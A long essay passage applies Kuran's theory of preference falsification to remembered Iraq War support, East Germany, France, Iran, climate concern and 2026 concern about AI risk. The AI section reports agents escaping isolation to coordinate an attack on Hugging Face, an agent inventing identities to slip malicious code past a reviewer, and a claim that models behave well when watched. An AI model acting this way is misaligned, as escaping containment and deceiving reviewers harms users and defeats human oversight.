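The gap was larger in the United States. Frankovic (2015), in *Americans 'remember' opposing the Iraq War*, found that 38% of Americans recalled supporting the decision to send troops, 25 points below the 63% support that Gallup had measured less than a month before the invasion. The size of the gap depends on which earlier poll is used. Reason's *Poll Reveals Americans Supported Iraq War in 2003* compares a recalled 39% with the 72% that the Pew Research Center recorded in March 2003, as the war began, a gap of 33 points.

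The 2015 and 2003 polls covered different populations, because some of the earlier adults had died and anyone under 30 in 2015 had been too young to take part in 2003. In the American poll, Frankovic found that 41% of people aged 30 and over recalled supporting the war, so excluding younger people closes only three points of the gap between recalled support and the support measured in 2003.

Memories also differed by party. In 2003, 84% of Republicans had favoured sending troops, and in 2015 two-thirds recalled having done so. More than half of Democrats had favoured it, but only 19% recalled it. Republicans were also the only group in which a majority still thought in 2015 that sending troops had been right. Ross's theory predicts that Republicans would recall their views more accurately, because people who use their present views as a guide to their past ones make smaller errors when those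 views have changed less. The difference also fits Kuran's argument from prudence, because a Democrat in 2015 had more to lose than a Republican by admitting to having backed the war. Some people had also changed party, perhaps because of the war, so the Democrats of 2003 and 2015 were not quite comparable.

### Errors in the other direction

Smith (1982), in *Recalling Attitudes*, found a case where people's errors in recalling their earlier opinions favoured the view that had become less respectable, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly rewrite their past to look good. In the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, 39% of white respondents favoured laws against interracial marriage in 1972, and 33% did in 1982. Smith showed that this fall came entirely from older generations dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. When he weighted the 1982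 answers by year of birth to match the adults of 1972, about 40% were still in favour, so people in those generations had hardly changed.

Yet when Smith weighted their recollections in the same way, 47% recalled having favoured such laws in 1972, more than had actually favoured them at the time. Support for the laws had since declined. Smith suggests that people sometimes infer their old opinions from what they know about changes in the country. On this explanation, they knew that America had become more tolerant and assumed that they had too.

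The errors about communism were larger still. Smith's respondents overstated by 26.5 points the share who had called it the worst form of government in the early 1970s. They thought they had been more hostile to it then than in 1982, but they had been less hostile. Smith guesses that they were thinking of the anti-communism of the early 1950s. On school bussing, where national opinion had changed little, recalled opinion closely matched the record.

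Smith also found signs that most people repeated their present answer when asked about the past. Depending on the question, 87% to 93% gave the same answer for 1972 as for 1982. When the survey had asked the same people such questions twice, four to six weeks apart, 81% to 86% had given the same answer both times. People cannot really have been more consistent over ten years than over six weeks. The 1982 survey asked about the past immediately after the present, which may have encouraged people to repeat themselves. However, Smith notes that the weighted 1982 opinions matched those of 1972 better than people's recollections did, so guessing from the present was a reasonable strategy on these questions.

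Many people who say they have always held a view are right. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which party loyalty stayed the same over almost four decades. Such testimony is least reliable after a large shift, when many people have changed their minds and historians most want to know what they used to think.

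These studies support Kuran's prediction that people redate their opinions, but they give less support to his explanation. Honest guesswork can account for nearly all the experimental results. Prudence probably also contributes when people could lose a job or a friendship over an old opinion, but the experiments don't test such cases, and the polls on the Iraq War don't separate the two causes. Smith's result on interracial marriage also suggests that the direction of the errors depends on how people think opinion changed. People who believe that sensible people always knew the truth may remember having known it, while those who believe that nobody took the question seriously until recently may forget that they themselves once did.

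### How rewriting affects whether a shift lasts

Suppose again that 80% of people publicly support a new position and the tipping point is 50%, and that a scandal then discredits some of its best-known advocates. People who remember how suddenly support appeared may expect it to fall to 45%, which is below the tipping point, so support collapses. People who think most of their neighbours have believed in the position for decades may expect support to fall only to 65%, in which case it recovers. Remembering support as older than it is can therefore make a shift last longer, even when the rewards for supporting the position and people's private preferences are the same.

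False memories of past opposition also make the new consensus look safer than it is. If a second scandal pushed expectations below 50%, support would collapse just as it would have before. Remembering how popular the old order was keeps people alert to that danger, but someone who wrongly remembers having always opposed it has forgotten their own support for it.

People also seem to expect their views to last longer than they do. Lowenthal and Loewenstein asked their voters in August whether their ratings would move by at least 10 points within two months. About 70% thought their rating on welfare reform would probably move less than that, but only 45% of ratings did. The researchers suggest that hindsight bias may be partly responsible, because people who remember few surprises do not expect new events to change their minds. Wolfe and Williams add that people who overestimate how fixed their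 beliefs are may be less willing to read opposing arguments, which would help keep those beliefs in place.

A false memory can also change what a person privately thinks. Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their opinions on political issues, then secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. Many participants accepted the altered answers as their own. When the researchers asked again a week later, these people's opinions had shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those who had explained the reasons for them. Someone who tells friends for years that she was an early believer, and explains why, may become a firmer believer as a result. If enough people do this, private support for the new position would grow after the initial shift, and the consensus would be harder to reverse.

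This feedback is plausible, but the evidence covers only parts of it. The recall studies measured how people remembered their own past opinions, while Kuran's model depends on what people expect of others. None of the studies tested whether people who overestimate how long they have held an opinion also overestimate how long everyone else has held it.

Misremembering their earlier opinions could also make it easier for people to change their minds. People dislike appearing inconsistent, so someone who remembers loudly defending a position has a reason to stick to it. If he forgets that he defended it, he can drop it without feeling that he has changed sides. Many Britons and Americans who had supported the Iraq War turned against it, and a good number of them came to remember opposing it from the start.

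## What happened after past shifts in opinion

Unlike the people who wrongly remembered opposing the Iraq War, most East Germans did not claim to have foreseen their revolution. *Now out of Never* draws on a survey that the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, ran from 17 February to 15 March 1990, about four months after the Berlin Wall fell. At Kuran's request, the institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected "such a peaceful revolution". Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said they had not expected it at all.

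### East Germany, 1989

Hindsight bias should have led people to claim more foresight than this, but the theory predicts only the direction of the error, not its size, so even 23% could be a large exaggeration. Nobody asked East Germans the question in early 1989, so their later answers can't be checked against earlier ones. The closest dated record comes from West Germany, where pollsters had asked since 1951 whether people expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports that 7% thought this certain or probable in 1983, and 23% did in 1989, after reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised hopes. "The foreseeable future" could mean decades, so far fewer probably expected it within a year.

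The wording of Kuran's question may have increased the number who admitted surprise. Someone who had expected an uprising and a massacre could truthfully say that a peaceful revolution surprised them. Damm et al. (2009) point out in *Wende oder friedliche Revolution* that violence seemed imminent on many occasions that autumn.

East Germans also had little to lose by admitting surprise, because nearly everyone else was surprised too. People can claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did, as Kuran expects, without claiming to have predicted its fall. A former official who says he thought he was the only doubter also has an excuse for his years of silence. The Allensbach question therefore tested whether people exaggerated their foresight, but not whether they misrepresented their past loyalties.

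The survey was probably sound. Noelle-Neumann and Hallemann report in *No unexplored territory left on the German map* that the institute successfully forecast three elections in 1990 using methods that were new to East Germany.

The protesters' expectations are harder to establish. In the last mass revolt, in June 1953, 500,000 people rose against the regime, which put them down by force. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September 1989, with more than 300,000 turning out on 6 November. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 about that autumn. They found that political discontent, but not economic discontent, was a major reason for joining the protests. They also concluded that people had protested partly because they overestimated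 their chances of success.

Lohmann, a political scientist, praised the book for testing a theory against systematic data, which few accounts of the revolution had done. But she thought the survey data were inadequate and that the book neglected better theories of collective action. In her own model, published in 1994, people use the size of each demonstration to estimate how many others dislike the regime, and use that estimate to decide whether to join the next one. Opp replied that her model made unrealistic assumptions and lacked supporting data, and that surveys reveal far more about what protesters thought.

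Opp is right that a formal model cannot show what people in Leipzig expected. But his survey is weak evidence on this point because it was conducted after they had won, and hindsight bias alone could produce the pattern he found. It is also odd to say that people overestimated the odds of something that then happened, unless they overestimated how much their own presence would contribute.

The two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone who in February 1989 expected nothing to change could have felt hopeful by October, with tens of thousands of others in the street. But if Opp is right about the hope, some protesters went partly because they thought it would help, whereas Kuran's model assumes they took the outcome as given.

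### Whether East German opinion held

East Germany held a free election on 18 March 1990, three days after the Allensbach survey ended. Kuran defines a private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot, and this election came close to that. Gieseke (2015) describes the result as the verdict of a "silent majority". The winners were conservative parties that had promised the fastest route to unification. The reformed communists received about 16% of the vote, and the alliance of dissident groups that had openly opposed the old regime received about 3%.

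The people who first spoke up were a poor guide to what the rest wanted. Many dissidents had hoped for a reformed, separate East Germany. Most voters also wanted the old regime gone, but they disagreed with the dissidents about what should replace it.

Support for the change lasted. The Local's *Every eighth German wants the Wall back* (2009) reports on a poll of 1,008 Germans in which 79% called the opening of the Wall and reunification a godsend, with almost no difference between east and west. Support was this high even though 49% of those in the east and 32% in the west complained of inequality. No government had to punish nostalgia to maintain it, although by then there was no East German state to go back to.

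Memories of who had taken part are harder to check. Humanistische Union's *Zwanzig Jahre friedliche Revolution* reports that about 40% of East Germans aged 35 and over said they had joined demonstrations or other protests in 1989, and only 12% said they had been against them. The first figure includes workplace meetings, so it may be roughly right. The second looks low for a country where nearly a fifth of adults had belonged to the ruling party. But many members had joined to help their careers, and the oldest, who were perhaps the most loyal, had died by 2009.

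Scholars still disagree about who brought the East German regime down. *Die Initiatoren und Multiplikatoren der Proteste Anfang Oktober 1989* (Kowalczuk 2019) reports that the sociologist Detlef Pollack dismissed as a fairy tale the idea that the civil rights movement had any part in the revolution. Pollack pointed to a failing economy, leaders who could no longer act, and a Soviet leader unwilling to prop them up. Kowalczuk, a historian, defended the role of the people who had started and spread the protests. Germans also disagree about what to call the events. The ruling party's new leader used *Wende*, or "turn", in October 1989 for his own reforms, while "peaceful revolution" implies that the crowds brought about the change.

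People seem to remember East Germany's Peaceful Revolution as the work of the crowds. osna.fm's *East Germans Value Peaceful Revolution's Legacy* reports a 2024 poll of 1,000 adults in the east, in which 77% named the courage of East Germans as the key factor. They may be right, though the answer also flatters East Germans.

Historians of 1989 have better evidence than most. According to The New York Review of Books, the most interesting discoveries in books published for the twentieth anniversary came from Soviet, American and German archives. Some communist governments had also polled their citizens in secret. The Czechoslovak government printed a warning in each issue of its polling bulletin that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Historians can learn from such polls what people said before the revolution gave them a reason to change their story, but not what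 they were afraid to tell a government pollster.

### France, 1789

Tocqueville published *The Old Regime and the Revolution* in 1856, when almost nobody who had been an adult in 1789 was still alive. He worked from the minutes of provincial assemblies, the written instructions that voters gave their deputies, and confidential government files. Kuran says that when Tocqueville used later writings, he looked for differences from the earlier documents, which could reveal people's attempts to erase their former selves.

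The older papers contain opinions that later became embarrassing or absurd. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support, although it was about to become the revolution's main source of support. The aristocrats worried more about the king's encroachments on their rights than about middle-class frustration. After the Terror, when the revolutionary government executed thousands of suspected enemies, few people writing memoirs would have wanted to admit they had been so wrong.

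But Tocqueville's method could not protect him from pretence at the time, because documents written before a revolution are not always candid. Villagers usually agreed on their instructions to deputies at open meetings, often with the local lord's judge presiding, and many copied from circulating models. These papers record what people were willing to say in front of their neighbours and superiors. Confidential files come closer to private opinion, though officials reporting to a minister also had reason to please him.

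The revolutionary government tried hard to make the new loyalties last, and Kuran describes it as obsessed with exposing hypocrites. Napoleon's empire still replaced the republic within twelve years, and in 1814 the old royal family returned. But the restored king's constitution kept equality before the law and confirmed that people who had bought land confiscated from the Church could keep it.

This is a kind of hysteresis, because restoring the monarchy did not restore what had disappeared with it. That probably had more to do with the many families who now owned the land and would have fought to keep it than with expectations about public opinion. Loyalty to the republic, which the government had enforced by terror, proved much easier to reverse.

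### Iran, 1979

In Iran, the Shah's household was as badly informed as the CIA. In May 1978, eight months before the Shah fled, Empress Farah asked who Khomeini was. In June the Shah still believed the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. The leaders of Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, made the same mistake, and the party later sacked them for it.

Kuran adds that the Soviet Union, China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan all supported the Shah almost to the end, and infers that the Soviets expected him to survive. This is weaker evidence, because a government can publicly back an ally it privately expects to fall. Deserting him would hasten his fall and alarm its other allies. Kuran's distinction between public and private preferences applies to governments as well as citizens.

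Within a decade of the Iranian Revolution, scores of books and articles had explained why it happened. They blamed the Shah's corruption, his brutal secret police, his apparent disdain for Islam or his economic policies, and nearly all implied that his fall was inevitable. One explanation was that Iranians were disappointed when oil revenues declined after 1975. Kuran objects that some groups in Iran had felt deprived throughout the 1960s and 1970s. Turkey, Brazil and India went through painful economic adjustments in the 1970s without a revolution.

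These explanations may identify real grievances, but they don't account for why so many well-informed people who saw the same grievances in 1977 expected the Shah to stay. Some of the later victors had given observers few signs of opposition. Ayatollah Beheshti and other clerics who became prominent afterwards had restrained their criticism until the eve of the revolution, and some clerics had even served in organisations linked to the Shah's government.

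The new regime did not trust its own coalition. Khomeini had appealed to the devout, the poor and the Marxists by offering each something different, and he could not satisfy them all once he was in power. The regime purged former allies and set up bodies such as the Center for Combating Sin to police behaviour. In 1982 it accused Ayatollah Shariatmadari, a senior cleric who had opposed key parts of Khomeini's programme, of treason and put him under house arrest.

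The Islamic Republic outlasted Khomeini's death in 1989 by more than three decades, despite mass protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022. Its survival shows that enforcement can preserve a regime for a long time, but it is little evidence of how many Iranians privately support the regime. The potential for a reversal could be small or very large, and repression would hide it either way.

### Climate concern and the 2008 recession

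American concern about climate change fell after 2008 and later recovered, without a regime enforcing either view. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every March how much they worry about global warming. The table compares the share who worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" with the US unemployment rate in the same month.

| March of | Worried | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 66% | 5.1% |
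| 2009 | 60% | 8.7% |
| 2010 | 52% | 9.9% |
| 2012 | 55% | 8.2% |
| 2015 | 55% | 5.4% |
| 2016 | 64% | 5.0% |

People's stated beliefs also changed. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009.

The decline began before "Climategate", the release in November 2009 of emails that hackers had stolen from climate scientists at a British university. Many commentators blamed the emails for the decline, but Pew had already measured its 14-point drop by then.

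Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal, in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), argued that the recession was the main cause of the decline. Concern had also fallen in Europe, and they thought that partisan politics, media coverage and the weather could not explain how suddenly opinion had changed. While concern was still low, they predicted that belief in climate change would rebound once the job market improved, but not before. This turned out to be broadly right.

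Other researchers gave politics a larger role. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that concern depended mainly on the economy and on what politicians were saying. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, in *Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2017), used surveys that had questioned the same people before and after the crash. They found that people whose own finances or local economy had suffered did not lose more concern than others. The researchers thought changing signals from political leaders were a likelier cause of the decline.

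Comparing individuals in this way could miss a national anxiety that affected everyone, including people who kept their jobs. The recession probably explains much of the timing, while politics helps explain who changed their minds. Neither explanation requires anyone to have hidden a view. A person who fears losing their house may think less about the climate and give Gallup a different answer without feeling any social pressure.

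Concern recovered more slowly than the economy. In March 2015 unemployment was almost back to its 2008 level, but worry was still 11 points lower than in 2008. Worry then rose 9 points in a year that included record global temperatures and an unusually warm American winter. The delay could be a weak form of hysteresis, in which concern stayed low until the weather pushed it back up. It could also mean that households took years to feel secure again, whatever the unemployment rate.

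The national average also hides a large difference between the parties. In 2018, Gallup found that 91% of Democrats worried about global warming, compared with 33% of Republicans. If people care mostly about approval from their own side, each party could have its own stable level of expressed concern.

### What kept the new opinions in place

East Germany under communism is the clearest evidence that enforcement can sustain a public consensus for decades without making it secure. The regime punished dissent for forty years, then lost its apparent support in a few weeks. United Germany didn't need such penalties, because most East Germans had voted for unification in a secret ballot. Private agreement seems to protect a consensus better than enforcement does, at least where people can see that others share it.

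New institutions also helped. Unification abolished the state that a counter-revolution would have had to recapture. In France, the sale of Church land gave its buyers a reason to defend one part of the revolution, whatever they thought of the rest. In Iran, the new institutions mostly enforced conformity, so their effect is hard to separate from that of repression.

American climate concern had much less institutional support. A bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but failed in the Senate the following year. Concern recovered anyway, which suggests that many people had kept the underlying belief while other worries took priority, or could easily be persuaded of it again. Expressed concern can therefore recover from a dip even when no law or authority sustains it.

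None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single factor. East Germans got a new state, new laws and a richer neighbour's money at the same time, so nobody can say how long their support would have lasted with only one of them. The four cases can show that a particular factor is not always necessary, but they differ in too many ways to show how much each one contributes.

### The shifts that never happened

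Kuran chose France, Russia and Iran because each had a revolution that surprised people. Such cases can help show how a sudden shift happens, but not how often. Suppose 200 governments face widespread hidden discontent and ten of them fall to revolution within a decade. A historian who studies only those ten will find hidden discontent every time and may conclude that it usually leads to revolution, when it did so in only 5% of cases.

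France came close to revolution many times before 1789. The authorities tolerated riots as long as the rioters limited the violence and kept away from certain districts, and the rioters regularly complied and went home. An observer who expected each riot to bring down the monarchy would have been wrong many times before being right. Similarly, anyone who predicted each year after 1953 that East Germany would have no mass uprising in the next year was right 35 times in a row.

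Scholars tend to switch explanations once a shift occurs. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Worth Reading (Sept. 30, 2014)* summarises an article by Marc Morjé Howard and Meir Walters on why most research before 1989, and before the Arab uprisings of 2011, had suggested that the regimes would persist. In *The Arab Spring Uncoiled*, Kurzman remarks that if a journal issue on Middle Eastern protest had appeared two years earlier, it would probably have tried to explain why opposition movements failed. He adds that the causes usually cited for the 2011 uprisings do not match where protest was greatest.

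*Never out of Now* compares surveys from before and after the Arab Spring and finds that criticism of the regime decreased in some authoritarian countries, an effect that a study of successful revolutions would miss. The proposed reason is that a revolution elsewhere makes one at home seem more likely to succeed, which alarms people who expect something worse, such as civil war, to follow. Higher expectations of success may therefore make it harder for these people to speak out, whereas in Kuran's model they always make it easier.

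Choosing famous cases also makes shifts look more durable than they are. When troops crush an uprising within days, as they did in East Germany in 1953, historians classify it as a revolt rather than a change in public opinion. In a fairer test, researchers would start with a list of countries or issues drawn up before anyone knew the outcome and follow all of them for the same number of years, including those where nothing happened.

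## Is expressed concern about AI risk likely to last?

Concern about AI risk would be a fairer test of Kuran's theory than the French or Iranian revolution, because nobody yet knows how it will turn out and so nobody can have chosen it as an example for its outcome. This holds only if someone records now what people say and what each explanation predicts. Pollsters have surveyed the American public for years, but so far there is little evidence from AI company staff and government officials besides their public statements.

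### What Americans tell pollsters

The longest series of polls on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, less than two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more for 2025.

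| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The seven-point fall in the year to late 2024 is too large to be sampling noise, so concern about extinction has already faded once, although nothing obvious had made it riskier to voice. It then recovered, and no single event explains why. Answers to a broader question followed a similar path. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

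In the Pew Research Center's series, by contrast, concern rose and has not fallen back. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the latest figure as 52%, with 9% saying they are more excited than concerned.

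We can't tell from Pew's data whether concern about AI would outlast its cause. Concern jumped and then plateaued, as it would under hysteresis, but the most likely cause of the jump is the arrival of ChatGPT and its successors, which are still around.

### Did concern jump in autumn 2026?

Pew did its latest interviews in June 2026, before that summer's widely reported incidents with AI agents and before September's public warnings. Polls taken after the warnings found a lot of concern but surprisingly little sign of a sudden increase.

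Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. So the rise on that question came before the incidents, and the figure did not rise further after them.

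*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August. That was a record, but Ipsos had asked the question only since March, and a three-point change could easily be chance. Opinion on the pace of development was settled early. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reports that 77% already wanted companies to develop AI slowly in May 2025. A year later, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports the October 2026 figure from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. These polls show no jump in concern about pace, and the apparent decline may not be real because the pollsters worded their questions differently.

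Concern about extinction may have risen more than general unease. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives (45% to 44%). If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

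Wording affects these results at least as much as events do:

| What people agreed with | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | about two-thirds |
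| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |

The first row comes from a YouGov poll of registered voters reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Quinnipiac's wording in the last row, "could potentially threaten", is nearly as mild, since people can agree with it while accepting very little, and its result is about the same. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 43% from 2025 would show a 30-point rise, but that may mostly reflect the change of question.

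"Concerned" is also a vague word. A commenter under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that people may answer based on how likely they think extinction is or how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say "very concerned".

Support for a pause also depends on the options a poll offers. When a Politico poll in mid-September asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

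### A worry that costs little to state

Most people face no penalty for telling a pollster that AI might end humanity. YouGov surveys people online, which is close to a secret ballot, so its figures are probably a fair measure of private belief. Quinnipiac surveys people by telephone, and someone speaking to an interviewer may adjust an answer a little toward what seems respectable.

If polls measure private belief, large numbers of Americans were privately uneasy well before AI executives began calling for a slowdown, though they were not necessarily hiding it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two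 other issues above AI.

A belief held that lightly can spread and fade easily. In Kuran's terms, the utility of integrity is small, because few people feel they are betraying themselves by saying something else. In YouGov's series, for example, the extinction figure fell by about ten points in the twenty months after April 2023, as other subjects took over the news, but never dropped below a third. If nothing dramatic happens, I expect most of the 2026 increase to disappear within two years, with a substantial minority still worried.

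General unease about AI has more to sustain it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in the year to 2026. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that about two-thirds oppose building new data centres. People who dislike AI for these reasons may be more willing to believe that it is also dangerous. If so, fear of extinction could last as long as these complaints do, even if people stopped paying attention to the arguments for it.

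### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes three incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of the restricted environments meant to contain them. The best known was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked out how to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week.

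In another incident, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, inventing several identities to win a human reviewer's approval. In the third, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. Techdirt's writer objects to the word "rogue" because it encourages readers to think of the agents as people and obscures other issues. The incidents still worried specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped, but the scale surprised her.

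About two weeks after METR published its findings on 26 August, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Ball recounts what followed in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging American AI companies to slow down together. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

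Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher set all this off, since others had made the same claims for years. In a threshold model, the same statement can have no effect in one year and start a cascade in another, depending on how close other people are to speaking. That explanation is a little too easy, because it would fit any surprise. METR's report had also just given people a concrete reason to listen, and Coxon might have attracted far less attention without it.

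### AI company staff

An employee who warns about their employer's product risks losing their job, their reputation among colleagues and possibly a lot of money in shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is very direct evidence of social pressure, although it shows self-censorship rather than feigned agreement.

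Staff could already discuss the risk of extinction, which the chief executives of the largest AI companies had ranked alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement they signed in 2023. It was much harder for staff to say that their own company should slow down or stop. Once Amodei and Altman had said something similar in September 2026, an employee who repeated it was agreeing with their chief executive, so statements made after that date are weaker evidence of private conviction than Coxon's was.

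*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for almost five years, does better on this test because it goes beyond what the executives proposed. The researcher argues that pacing development more carefully will not be enough. The researcher also describes being persuaded, partly by the agent incidents, after expecting language models to become a bounded, safe technology like earlier kinds of AI. But many colleagues reportedly accept the concerns and carry on because they expect better models to help solve the problem, which suggests that some of the agreement already existed.

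Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. People who speak to a reporter anonymously have less reason to pretend, but they choose whether to speak, so the article can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

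Concern about AI risk will probably last longer among employees of AI companies than among the public, because employees work closely with the systems and many have now publicly taken a position under their own names. But their concern is more likely to last than their willingness to express it. If executives stopped supporting a slowdown, these employees might go quiet again.

### Officials

Governments have already expressed strong concern about AI risk and then backed away from it. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. A later summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The United States and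 Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

Officials dropped the language of catastrophe within fifteen months. In the United States, an election had replaced most of the people involved, so the change is weak evidence about whether anyone had been pretending. It does suggest that governments don't stick to a declared position for long without laws or budgets behind it. YouGov's extinction figure was also near its low point in early 2025, and politicians may have noticed that voters weren't asking about the subject.

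President Trump's statements on AI risk varied during 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

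These remarks are compatible with almost any private view. He was addressing voters, investors, China and other foreign governments, each of whom might reward a different answer. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, which gave him a reason to sound more cautious whatever he believed. Officials are the most likely of the three groups to change what they say again.

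### Three explanations and what they predict

Concern may have become more visible because people who were already worried felt free to say so, because the incidents persuaded people, or because worry became respectable and others joined in. To tell these apart, let P be the share who express concern anonymously and S the share who express it in front of others.

| | Hidden concern released | New information | Worry became respectable |
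|---|---|---|---|
| During the shift | S rises toward P, and P stays flat | P and S both rise | S rises above P |
| If incidents stop | Little change | P and S drift down | S holds while prominent people stay worried |
| If speaking up becomes costly | S falls, P holds | S falls, P holds | S falls to P or below |
| If the issue turns partisan | S splits by party, P does not | Both split if the parties trust different sources | S splits, with most pretence where worry is the norm |

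The predictions for a halt in incidents follow from why each kind of person expresses concern. People who were worried before 2026 did not need the incidents to become worried, and people who joined in for approval are responding to what others think. Only people persuaded by the incidents have a direct reason to reconsider when the incidents stop.

How fast that person should reconsider depends on what they would expect to see if the technology were dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems are prone to escape control, and expects a serious incident to become public in 30% of months if they are and 5% if they are not. Six months without such an incident multiply the odds that AI systems are prone to escape control by (0.70/0.95)⁶, or about 0.16, so the person's confidence falls from 50% to 14%.

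The OpenAI researcher says models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that they will behave well whenever they think people are watching. If so, the calculation above gives no reason for concern to fall, because quiet months are about equally likely on both views and don't change the odds. Concern based on this argument is much more durable, but reassuring evidence can hardly reduce it. Critics can fairly object to that, even if the argument is correct.

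People might also stop supporting a slowdown in AI if it meant falling share prices or losing ground to China, even if they still thought AI was just as dangerous. Or they might lower their estimate of the danger too, as some Americans may have done with climate change during the 2008 recession. Reuters reports that 73% of respondents thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the reverse. Most of these respondents have not yet faced economic losses from the choice they favored.

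None of the three explanations fits the public very well, since public unease grew mainly before the incidents and people were never penalized much for expressing it. For AI company staff, the evidence suggests a mixture of released concern and new information. Respectability seems to best explain the shift among politicians and among executives who had resisted any slowdown, but it is also the hardest explanation to demonstrate, because it is a claim about their sincerity.

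### The partisan split

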